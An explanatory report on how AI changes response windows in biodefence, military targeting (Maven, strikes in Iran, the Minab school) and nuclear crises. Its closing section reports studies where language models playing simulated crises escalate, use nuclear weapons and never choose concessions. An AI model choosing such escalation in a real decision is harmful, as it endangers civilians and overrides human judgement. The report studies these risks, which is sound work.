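The formula doesn't apply to toxins, or to anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person. After an anthrax attack, the important period is the few days in which antibiotics can still prevent illness. The United States aims to supply a whole city with them within 48 hours.

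### Noticing the outbreak and identifying the agent

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December, about three weeks later. A laboratory in Shanghai had the virus's genome sequence by 5 January 2020, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

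Identifying the virus was fast, but sharing the result took longer than necessary. With a five-day doubling time, cases would grow 2.3-fold in the six days between sequencing and publication, and 64-fold in the 30 days between the WHO's first report and its declaration.

Monitoring sewage can give earlier warning because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. In New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020, coronavirus levels in sewage rose and fell one to four days before hospital admissions did. In the example, that lead would reduce the number of cases at the start of the response by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The gain can be larger when doctors aren't looking for the disease. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage although no one there was known to have been paralysed by it.

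Most sewage tests detect only agents chosen in advance, so they would miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. This costs more because nearly all the material comes from harmless microbes.

Nabi argues that American genetic surveillance, which mostly looks for variants of known pathogens in patients' samples, can't detect an AI-designed agent unlike any known organism. But doctors can notice an unusual illness without knowing the pathogen's sequence, as they did in Wuhan. Wittmann and colleagues find that current design tools mostly can't produce working proteins so different from natural ones. Nabi's argument is stronger for future tools, and for agents whose first symptoms look like ordinary flu.

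### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international plan, launched in 2021, to have three things ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat: an approved rapid test, a first authorised treatment, and a vaccine ready for production at scale. The 100 days do not include the time needed to notice the outbreak beforehand or most of the distribution afterwards.

For COVID-19, the first vaccine to pass a full-scale trial took 326 days from the publication of the genome:

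| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making trial doses and starting the first trial | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Trials, until the first proof that a vaccine worked | 16 March – 9 November | 238 |
| Review by the British regulator | 9 November – 2 December | 23 |

The first two rows describe Moderna's vaccine, but Pfizer and BioNTech's was the first shown to work and the first approved. The steps other than trials took 88 days, which would leave 12 days for testing in people on a 100-day schedule. The total was 307 days counting from the WHO's declaration, as the 100 Days Mission does.

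Vaccine trials are slow because enough volunteers have to catch the disease before researchers can tell whether the vaccine works. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes two ways to save time. Regulators can approve a trial's design before an outbreak, so that the trial can start at once. Researchers can also look for a correlate of protection, which is an immune response (such as a certain level of antibodies) that predicts whether a person is protected. If they find one, they may be able to judge a vaccine from blood samples without waiting for infections.

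Manufacturing delayed the first COVID-19 doses less than the trials did, because companies started production before they had the results. According to Nabi, the US programme that paid for much of this work spent $18 billion. Producing enough for everyone took much longer. At the end of 2021, more than a year after the first approval, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

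The WHO published instructions for a laboratory test two days after the genome appeared. But the mission's target is a rapid test that works at the point of care, and the WHO did not approve one until 236 days after its declaration. American regulators authorised the antiviral drug remdesivir after 92 days, within the mission's limit, but the drug already existed and its benefit turned out to be modest.

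### How close the mission is in 2026

In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the mission, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". New tests routinely miss it. In a study of the obstacles, more than 90% of the people consulted said developers struggle to get the patient samples and reference materials they need to check a test.

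The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* calls treatments the critical gap and finds that most candidate products are stuck in phase 1, the first small safety trials. Across the priority diseases, only three vaccines moved to a later phase between the last two scorecards.

Money is also short. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 (excluding two newly added diseases) fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. Funding for technologies that developers can adapt to a new virus rose by 21%. But in August 2025 the US government cancelled contracts worth up to $500 million for 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

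The Secretariat writes that AI is cutting development times from years to months. Its main examples come from early research and do not shorten clinical trials or increase vaccine production. AI has predicted the structures of proteins across the family of viruses that includes dengue and Zika, which may help researchers choose vaccine targets. VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better flu strains for vaccines than the WHO in 9 of 10 past seasons.

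For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, designing a vaccine instantly would save only two days. The design was quick because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. With an unfamiliar virus, the same research could take months or years, and AI might save much of that time. The Secretariat therefore sees most value in using AI between pandemics to build libraries of vaccine candidates. Those candidates would still need money for early trials, the stage at which many existing candidates have stalled.

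### The Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explored a deliberate attack in an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe the scenario. Extremists with scientific training use AI design tools to make a common childhood virus far more deadly, and release it in several cities. Fourteen senior officials and experts then discuss the response at three points in the story:

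| Date in the story | Event | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Outbreak detected | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5 |
| 12 August 2026 | WHO declares a pandemic emergency | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7 |
| 14 August 2027 | Vaccine distribution begins | 857 million | 60 million | 7.0 |

Cases double about every 10 days between the first two dates and about every 33 days, on average, over the following year. If the early rate had continued, about 47 million people would have caught the virus by 100 days after its detection. A vaccine that met the mission's target would therefore still have come too late for many people, though it would have arrived far sooner than the 13 months in the story.

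The share of patients who die also rises almost fivefold. Patients die some time after they fall ill, so early counts make a growing outbreak look milder than it is. Later in the story, hospitals run short of ventilators. An official who waits until the death rate is clear loses the weeks when there are still few cases.

The attackers buy their DNA and equipment by posing as a biotechnology start-up, so a thorough customer check could have stopped them before the outbreak, when it is easiest to act. Participants also suggested watching for suspicious patterns in laboratory supplies and payments. They thought ordinary regulation would be too slow to keep up with AI.

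NTI's organisers chose the virus, the dates and the assumptions behind the case numbers, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or how long a real response would take. But its timetable shows what specialists considered plausible. In the scenario, AI speeds up vaccine development, but the vaccine arrives slightly later than the first COVID-19 vaccines did.

### Protection that works against any agent

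Some defences work before anyone has identified the agent. High-quality masks filter out airborne particles whatever virus they carry. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer. These measures can slow an outbreak while scientists work on a vaccine, and an attacker can't easily design an airborne agent to evade them.

Small reductions in spread have large effects over 100 days. A five-day doubling time means, roughly, that every five days each case leads to two new ones. Suppose masks and cleaner air prevent a quarter of these infections:

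1. Each case now leads to 1.5 new ones instead of 2.
2. After 20 rounds of infection, one case has become 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, instead of about 1 million.
3. If the measures prevent half of the infections, each case leads to only one new case, and the outbreak stops growing.

In this example, preventing a quarter of infections reduces cases about 300-fold by day 100, while detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier reduces them eightfold. The comparison assumes that people use the measures from the first day and keep using them, which is unlikely if nobody has noticed the outbreak. Masks and air cleaning also do little against agents that spread through food, water or touch.

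These defences work quickly only if they are already in place. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. Factories can't make billions of masks in the time it takes cases to double a few times, and fitting filters to schools and offices takes years. An attacker might also choose or design an agent that resists the stockpiled drugs.

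### Does AI help defence as much as attack?

One participant in the Munich exercise argued that AI could make terrorists much more dangerous by giving them expertise they lack. States can already build biological weapons if they want to, so the participant expected AI mainly to improve their defences, through better surveillance and faster vaccines. Other participants doubted that AI would remove the practical obstacles for terrorists, who would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

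The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI shortens the time needed to develop biological capabilities that once took years of specialised work. It also asks the US government to invest in AI for surveillance, diagnosis, vaccines, drugs and DNA screening. Defenders have large advantages because they can work openly and have far more money, data and laboratories than any terrorist group.

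Nabi is more pessimistic. He argues that the United States has built its defences for natural pandemics, whereas an attacker can use AI to design an agent that evades existing vaccines and drugs. This is a good reason not to rely on a stockpile of one drug, but a weaker objection to vaccines developed after an attack, because their designers start from the genome of the agent that is spreading.

Defenders also have more to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one working agent and doesn't have to get approval to use it, while defenders have to show that a vaccine is safe and then deliver billions of doses. AI has so far done little to speed up either step. But attackers also have slow physical work to do, and in the novice laboratory trial there was no sign that chatbots from 2025 helped beginners complete it.

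Saving a month usually helps the defender more than the attacker. An attacker can prepare in secret for years and may lose little by waiting another month. Once the outbreak has begun, cases that double every five days will double six times in a month. But if AI also lets more people carry out attacks successfully, it will increase the number of attacks, and faster vaccines would only limit the damage from each one. Weighing the two effects requires an estimate of how many extra attacks AI would cause, and nobody has a reliable one.

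## How AI shortens military targeting decisions

When officers use AI to help choose targets, the response window depends on how long they have to check each recommendation. AI can produce recommendations much sooner, but commanders may use the time saved to strike earlier or more often.

### The targeting cycle

Targeting is a cycle of seven steps, and a decision-support system can do more at some of them than at others:

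| Step | What the software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search images, video and reports for possible targets | Decide what to look for |
| Identify | Match a site or vehicle to existing records | Judge what it is now and who is there |
| Choose a weapon | List available weapons, aircraft and crews | Pick the weapon and plan the mission |
| Legal review | Compare the target with lists of protected sites | Judge whether the attack is lawful |
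| Approve | Present the evidence in one place | Make the decision |
| Strike | Send the order to the right unit | Carry it out or call it off |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Work out what happened and why |

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain that such systems collect many kinds of data in one shared store, show each user the relevant part and pass decisions to other military systems. For example, once a person approves an artillery target, Maven sends the details and the order to fire to a suitable unit, so nobody has to retype them.

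The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, without much success. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, and by 2025 it had 20,000 active users across the armed forces. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record", according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

### The 72-hour air plan

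Air strikes planned in advance follow a 72-hour timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Staff spend about 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into a directive, 24 on the target list, 30 on matching targets with weapons and aircraft, and 6 on writing the orders. Some of these stages overlap, and the orders go out 12 hours before the first mission. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who had to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

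Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could do much of this work faster. Assigning and scheduling aircraft resembles the problem that delivery companies such as FedEx solve every day. With AI, this step might take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. Writing the orders would take only as long as checking them. These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the steps that remain slow limit the total time saved. If scheduling took 3 hours instead of 15 and nothing else changed, the cycle would still last 60 hours.

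They expect experienced people to keep choosing weapons. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped choose weapons for attacks on Iran. The two accounts are compatible if Maven offered options and people picked from them, but the officials' description doesn't make clear whether that happened.

### Which speed claims rest on measurements?

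The most quoted claim is that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. It comes from a 2024 analysis of the XVIII Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The figure compares staff numbers, not hours, and the two operations were 19 years apart. Computers and communications improved greatly in that time, so Maven probably didn't cause the whole hundredfold reduction.

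Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a March 2026 post, he wrote that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He didn't name the processes or give any measurements. The claim is believable for a search through thousands of images, but not for a lawyer's judgement about civilian harm. Cooper also wrote that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

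An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes "sub-90-second decision loops" in American operations. According to the essay's endnote, the figure comes from analysts' projections, and neither the Pentagon nor CENTCOM has validated it.

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built planning tools and tried them with American, British and Canadian operators. In a simulated battle, the tools had to produce possible plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes.

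| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Share of plans that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The colonel who leads the programme announced these as initial results. They compare the best software with typical human performance, which favours the software. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent, because he put the gain at "up to 90%", and cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes. The scenario was unclassified, and staff had to add the weather by hand.

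DASH is good evidence that software can draft a plan quickly under these conditions. But the published results don't include how long people took to check the drafts, which is needed to estimate the response window. One participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so the operators still had work to do. The experiment also tested how to carry out an attack but did not test whether a building on the target list was a military one.

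### How long could anyone check each target in Iran?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, The Washington Times (2026) reported from a Pentagon briefing. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The declaration is strong evidence that AI supported the campaign, but it doesn't show how many targets the military could have struck without AI.

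The number of people who reviewed these targets isn't public. Suppose it was a cell of 20, as in the XVIII Airborne Corps, and that all 20 worked for 24 hours without a break:

20 people × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 person-minutes per target

A 20-person cell that handles 1,000 targets in 24 hours can spend at most 28.8 person-minutes on each, including the legal review. If an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander share that time equally, each gets 7.2 minutes. If the 20 people work 12-hour shifts, the total falls to 14.4 person-minutes. A single commander who approves all 1,000 targets over the full 24 hours has 86 seconds for each.

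If a proper check takes 60 person-minutes, the window is 28.8 − 60 = −31.2 person-minutes per target. The cell could properly check 480 targets a day, or the force could enlarge it to 42 people to check every target. A faster computer doesn't change either number unless it also shortens the check.

The Cove gives a more alarming limit of under 48 seconds per target, apparently by dividing 12 hours by the roughly 900 strikes in that period. This assumes that one person reviewed the targets one after another. Twenty people working in parallel would have had 16 minutes per target.

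The pace was also uneven. Israel National News quotes Cooper's count of nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, The Cove gives 5,500 by 11 March, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April. The same imaginary cell of 20 would have had roughly this much time:

| Period | Targets per day | Person-minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 29 |
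| Next 76 hours | 320 | 90 |
| Following week, to 11 March | 500 | 58 |
| 11 March to 6 April | 290 | 100 |

This assumes that staff checked each target on the day of the strike, which is often untrue. According to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. If the cell had spent 30 days on the first 1,000 targets, it could have given each more than 14 person-hours.

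However, long planning doesn't guarantee a correct list. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a school that US missiles hit on the first day was reportedly on a target list, misidentified as a military site. Even a thorough review goes out of date, because a building that was a barracks when an analyst approved it may be a clinic by the time the war starts. Someone therefore has to check the target again shortly before the strike.

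### Automation bias and errors

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a form of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, that decision-support systems may encourage. Officers learn to double-check what they hear, sometimes after painful mistakes, but they may stop if they believe the system has already compared all the sources. Their superiors, impressed by how fast the system handles information, may then allow less time and fewer people for the judgements that still take time.

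A confidence score from the software is only a partial remedy, because an image classifier can give a wrong identification a high score. The classifier's accuracy may also drop in conditions its training didn't cover. For example, a model trained to spot tanks in European winter scenes may do badly in a desert.

Weaker review can lead to more wrong strikes even when the software is more accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. If careful reviewers catch 90% of these errors, the force strikes 2 wrong targets. If hurried reviewers catch only half, it strikes 10. Software that makes half as many errors would reduce this to 5, which is still more than the 2 struck with careful review and less accurate software.

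Those percentages are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The closest substitute is a before-and-after comparison. Project Maven's first AI tools, which recognised objects in drone video, reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, examined strikes there in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

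| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. With so few strikes, the rise in the share that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. The US government had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm, and the figures support that, but they don't show that it increased harm either.

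Shabibi also recounts one case from Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who later said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had found the vehicle, but someone still had to work out who was in it during the raid.

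### The school in Minab

The deadliest known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when the pace was highest. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are somewhat higher. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the two at some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times.

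The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that CENTCOM officers had created the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later reports offer several explanations for why nobody caught the mistake. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the platform used to develop targets.

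AI's role in the strike is still disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). In that article, retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision.

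Bloomberg and Petraeus could both be right, since a person can approve a machine's recommendation. The warnings are more relevant to decision time. If CNN's account is correct, software had flagged the stale data, but commanders went ahead for what two sources called "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. In that case, more time per target would not have helped unless the commanders had been willing to use it.

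Militaries made similar mistakes before they had such systems. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI system that copies the existing process can make the same kind of error faster.

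Lewis puts most weight on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and this last step was by far the slowest in the cycle. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of damage assessment took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A separate investigation reached CENTCOM in April, but the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings in late November. A US official told CNN that this investigation had replaced the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years.

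The strikes continued in the meantime, and the campaign had hit 5,500 targets by the time The New York Times reported the cause. CNN's sources described wider gaps in the Pentagon's targeting database. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that the military should have to pause and accept an independent audit after grave civilian harm, which no current rule requires. CENTCOM later tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

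### When a mistake is also misuse

People can misuse a decision-support system in three ways. The first is to target unlawfully, for example by attacking civilians or attacking without feasible precautions. The second is to exceed their authority, as when an officer approves a strike that only a more senior commander may order. The third is to rely on outputs that nobody has checked, which is misuse even if the target turns out to be legitimate.

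A strike that kills civilians by mistake doesn't automatically fall into any of these categories. Much depends on what the attackers knew and what they could have checked. Just Security notes that the naval buildings on the same block in Minab were a lawful target, so the legal dispute concerns the school building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

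If commanders did ignore warnings about the data, the case also fits the third form, although the unchecked output came as much from an old database as from AI. Human approval would then be a weak defence, because it was meant to be the check on that output.

### Can the time saved go to judgement?

Supporters of these systems reply that people also had too little time for judgement before AI. Retired general Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. An officer who decides without much of the available evidence isn't exercising much judgement, even with plenty of time to decide.

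Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air planners keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that different headquarters often hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list and another works from an old copy, the second may bomb the site. One shared, current list would remove that error, which resembles the failure to pass on the analyst's note about Minab. According to The Decoder, some experts think automated cross-checks could reduce such mistakes.

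Officers can use the time AI saves to judge each target more carefully or to handle more targets. Suppose an officer needs 50 minutes to assemble the evidence on a target and 10 to judge it, and software cuts the first task to 5 minutes. The officer can now spend 55 minutes judging each target, or keep judging each for 10 minutes and handle four times as many in the same period.

In Iran, commanders appear to have prioritized the number of targets they struck. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, while the people who review targets get very little time.

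Some military writers answer that an opponent may not allow a slower pace. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks now move too fast for people to follow without machine help. Annett would keep a human in the loop for the decisions with the most serious consequences and let people supervise the machine more loosely elsewhere. The essay offers no measurements. Its argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles and weakest for attacks on fixed buildings, where there is usually time for a slower decision.

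Better software alone may also save less time than commanders expect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle is access to the military's own data, much of which individual units keep in their own files. In their example, a planning system finds two available F-35 aircraft and two pilots for a mission. If the system lacks the pilots' qualifications, someone has to ask the squadron whether the pilots are allowed to use the missile. Units are often reluctant to share such records because others might misread them or find errors.

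Speeding up one part of the targeting process rarely helps much unless commanders also change who decides, who validates the information and who oversees the result. Lewis adds that militaries seldom get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

### Removing a model already in use

A commander who loses confidence in an AI model may not be able to replace it quickly. Before the war, the US military had built Anthropic's Claude into Maven. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

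The attack on Iran began the next day, and CENTCOM used Claude in it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* This use may have been authorized, because the government had allowed six months to phase the model out. The Cove, citing Defense One, reports that Pentagon officials expected separating Claude from Maven to take three to twelve months, up to twice as long as the phase-out allowed.

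The range is an estimate from March. It is plausible because a replacement has to work with Maven's data and connections, and staff have to test it and learn what kinds of errors it makes. Switching a model off takes far less time, but someone then has to do its work. A force that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20 can't easily restore it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such cuts leave militaries less able to cope when a system fails.

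Replacing the model would take just as long if it were removed because of a dangerous fault instead of a contract dispute. The United States struck its first 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, less than half the shortest estimated time for replacing the model.

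## How much time leaders have in a crisis between states

American commanders largely chose their own pace in Iran. In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the time a leader has to find out what is happening and decide what to do also depends on how soon the rival can strike.

### Why speed on one side takes time from the other

The argument that AI makes such crises more dangerous has five steps:

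1. Waiting is costly. A state that acts late may lose its weapons, its commanders or the chance to stop an attack.
2. AI lets one state find targets, plan and strike faster.
3. Its rival can't see how that state will use the software, so it prepares for the fastest attack it thinks possible.
4. To respond in time, the rival lets junior officers or machines act without asking, or its leader decides sooner on weaker evidence.
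5. The first state notices these changes and makes similar ones.

If all five are true, both states have less time, and a false alarm is more likely to start a war that neither wanted.

The war in Iran makes the fourth step easier to imagine, because the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) cites an estimate from a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates that the strike took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from finding the target to completion. It is hard to see how outsiders could time a secret operation to the second, but the estimate gives any leader who believes it a reason to authorise subordinates in advance to retaliate.

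The first step fails if a state's forces would survive a first strike. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can retaliate days later, so its leader gains little by acting within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* that AI software able to track other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt their ability to retaliate. It adds that AI could also give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster.

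The fourth step isn't inevitable either, because leaders have strong reasons to keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that only one person in China can order a nuclear launch, and argues that militaries feel little pressure to bring AI into nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of these decisions. But a leader who keeps the final decision can still make it too quickly, relying on a machine's summary.

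### The half hour of a missile's flight

The United States designed its launch system so that the president can receive a warning, decide and respond within the 30-minute flight of a long-range missile (*Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, 2017). The aim is to launch American land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. In the table, the detection time comes from Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, and the president's time from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The launch time comes from a 1975 RAND report cited by the National Security Archive (2019).

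| Step | Time | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | about 1 minute | Almost nothing |
| Staff confirm the attack and brief the president | about 12 minutes (the remainder) | Shorten it, or lengthen it with doubtful alarms |
| The president decides | less than 10 minutes | Lengthen it, if the previous step gets shorter |
| American missiles launch and reach high altitude | about 7 minutes | Almost nothing |

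The 12 minutes are what the other steps leave:

30 − 1 − 10 − 7 = 12 minutes

If AI halved the time for confirmation and briefing, the president would have 16 minutes instead of 10. This is the best argument for using AI in early warning, but the argument holds only if the military gives the saved minutes to the president. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that states will instead rush to automate their responses.

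NTI calculates that warning and decision together can take at most 28 minutes for land-based missiles, which take 2 minutes to launch, and 18 minutes for submarine missiles, which take 12. The 18-minute limit matters less than it seems, because submarines at sea don't have to launch before the attack arrives.

A government can also gain time without AI by giving up the plan to launch on warning. It would risk losing its land-based missiles but would no longer face the half-hour deadline. Other nuclear decisions can already take days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Congress was worried enough about the short deadline to request a study of ways to extend it, which became *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

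### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, reported a malfunction because he doubted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar, which can detect missiles only once they rise above the horizon, later found none. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

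Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. But because he doubted the alarm, they did not spend their few minutes responding to it, and there was time to check it against a second, independent sensor. Better software might have recognised the reflection, but it might also have made a similar mistake with high confidence, because no one has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

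The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that all nine nuclear-armed states are now removing this human margin with faster and more opaque systems. Other evidence suggests a slower change. Experts at workshops reported by FAS (2025) said AI was being used in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly early warning and signal processing. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, describes similar uses in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. The workshop experts worried less about AI outputs that people have time to check than about outputs meant for rapid decisions, when nobody can check them, which is close to the situation Petrov faced.

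### War games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how language models behave in simulated crises. In each run, one model played eight invented countries, choosing among 27 actions for each country over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's, and 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

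These rates depend heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One model in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the result shows that a sentence or two in the prompt can change the outcome.

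In the most relevant experiment on time pressure, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic attack on the rival's homeland in 76%. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases the simulation's random accidents had escalated a lesser choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

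Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games when there was one. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game that isolates the fear of being attacked first. In each round, two players choose to attack or do nothing. The best result is to attack a passive opponent, and the worst is to be passive while the opponent attacks. Four models played 320 games in all, 80 under each set of rules:

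| Rules | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Nearly all the wars in the basic game began in the first round. This fits the first step of the escalation argument, since the models attacked early when waiting was risky. Messages helped even though they were not binding.

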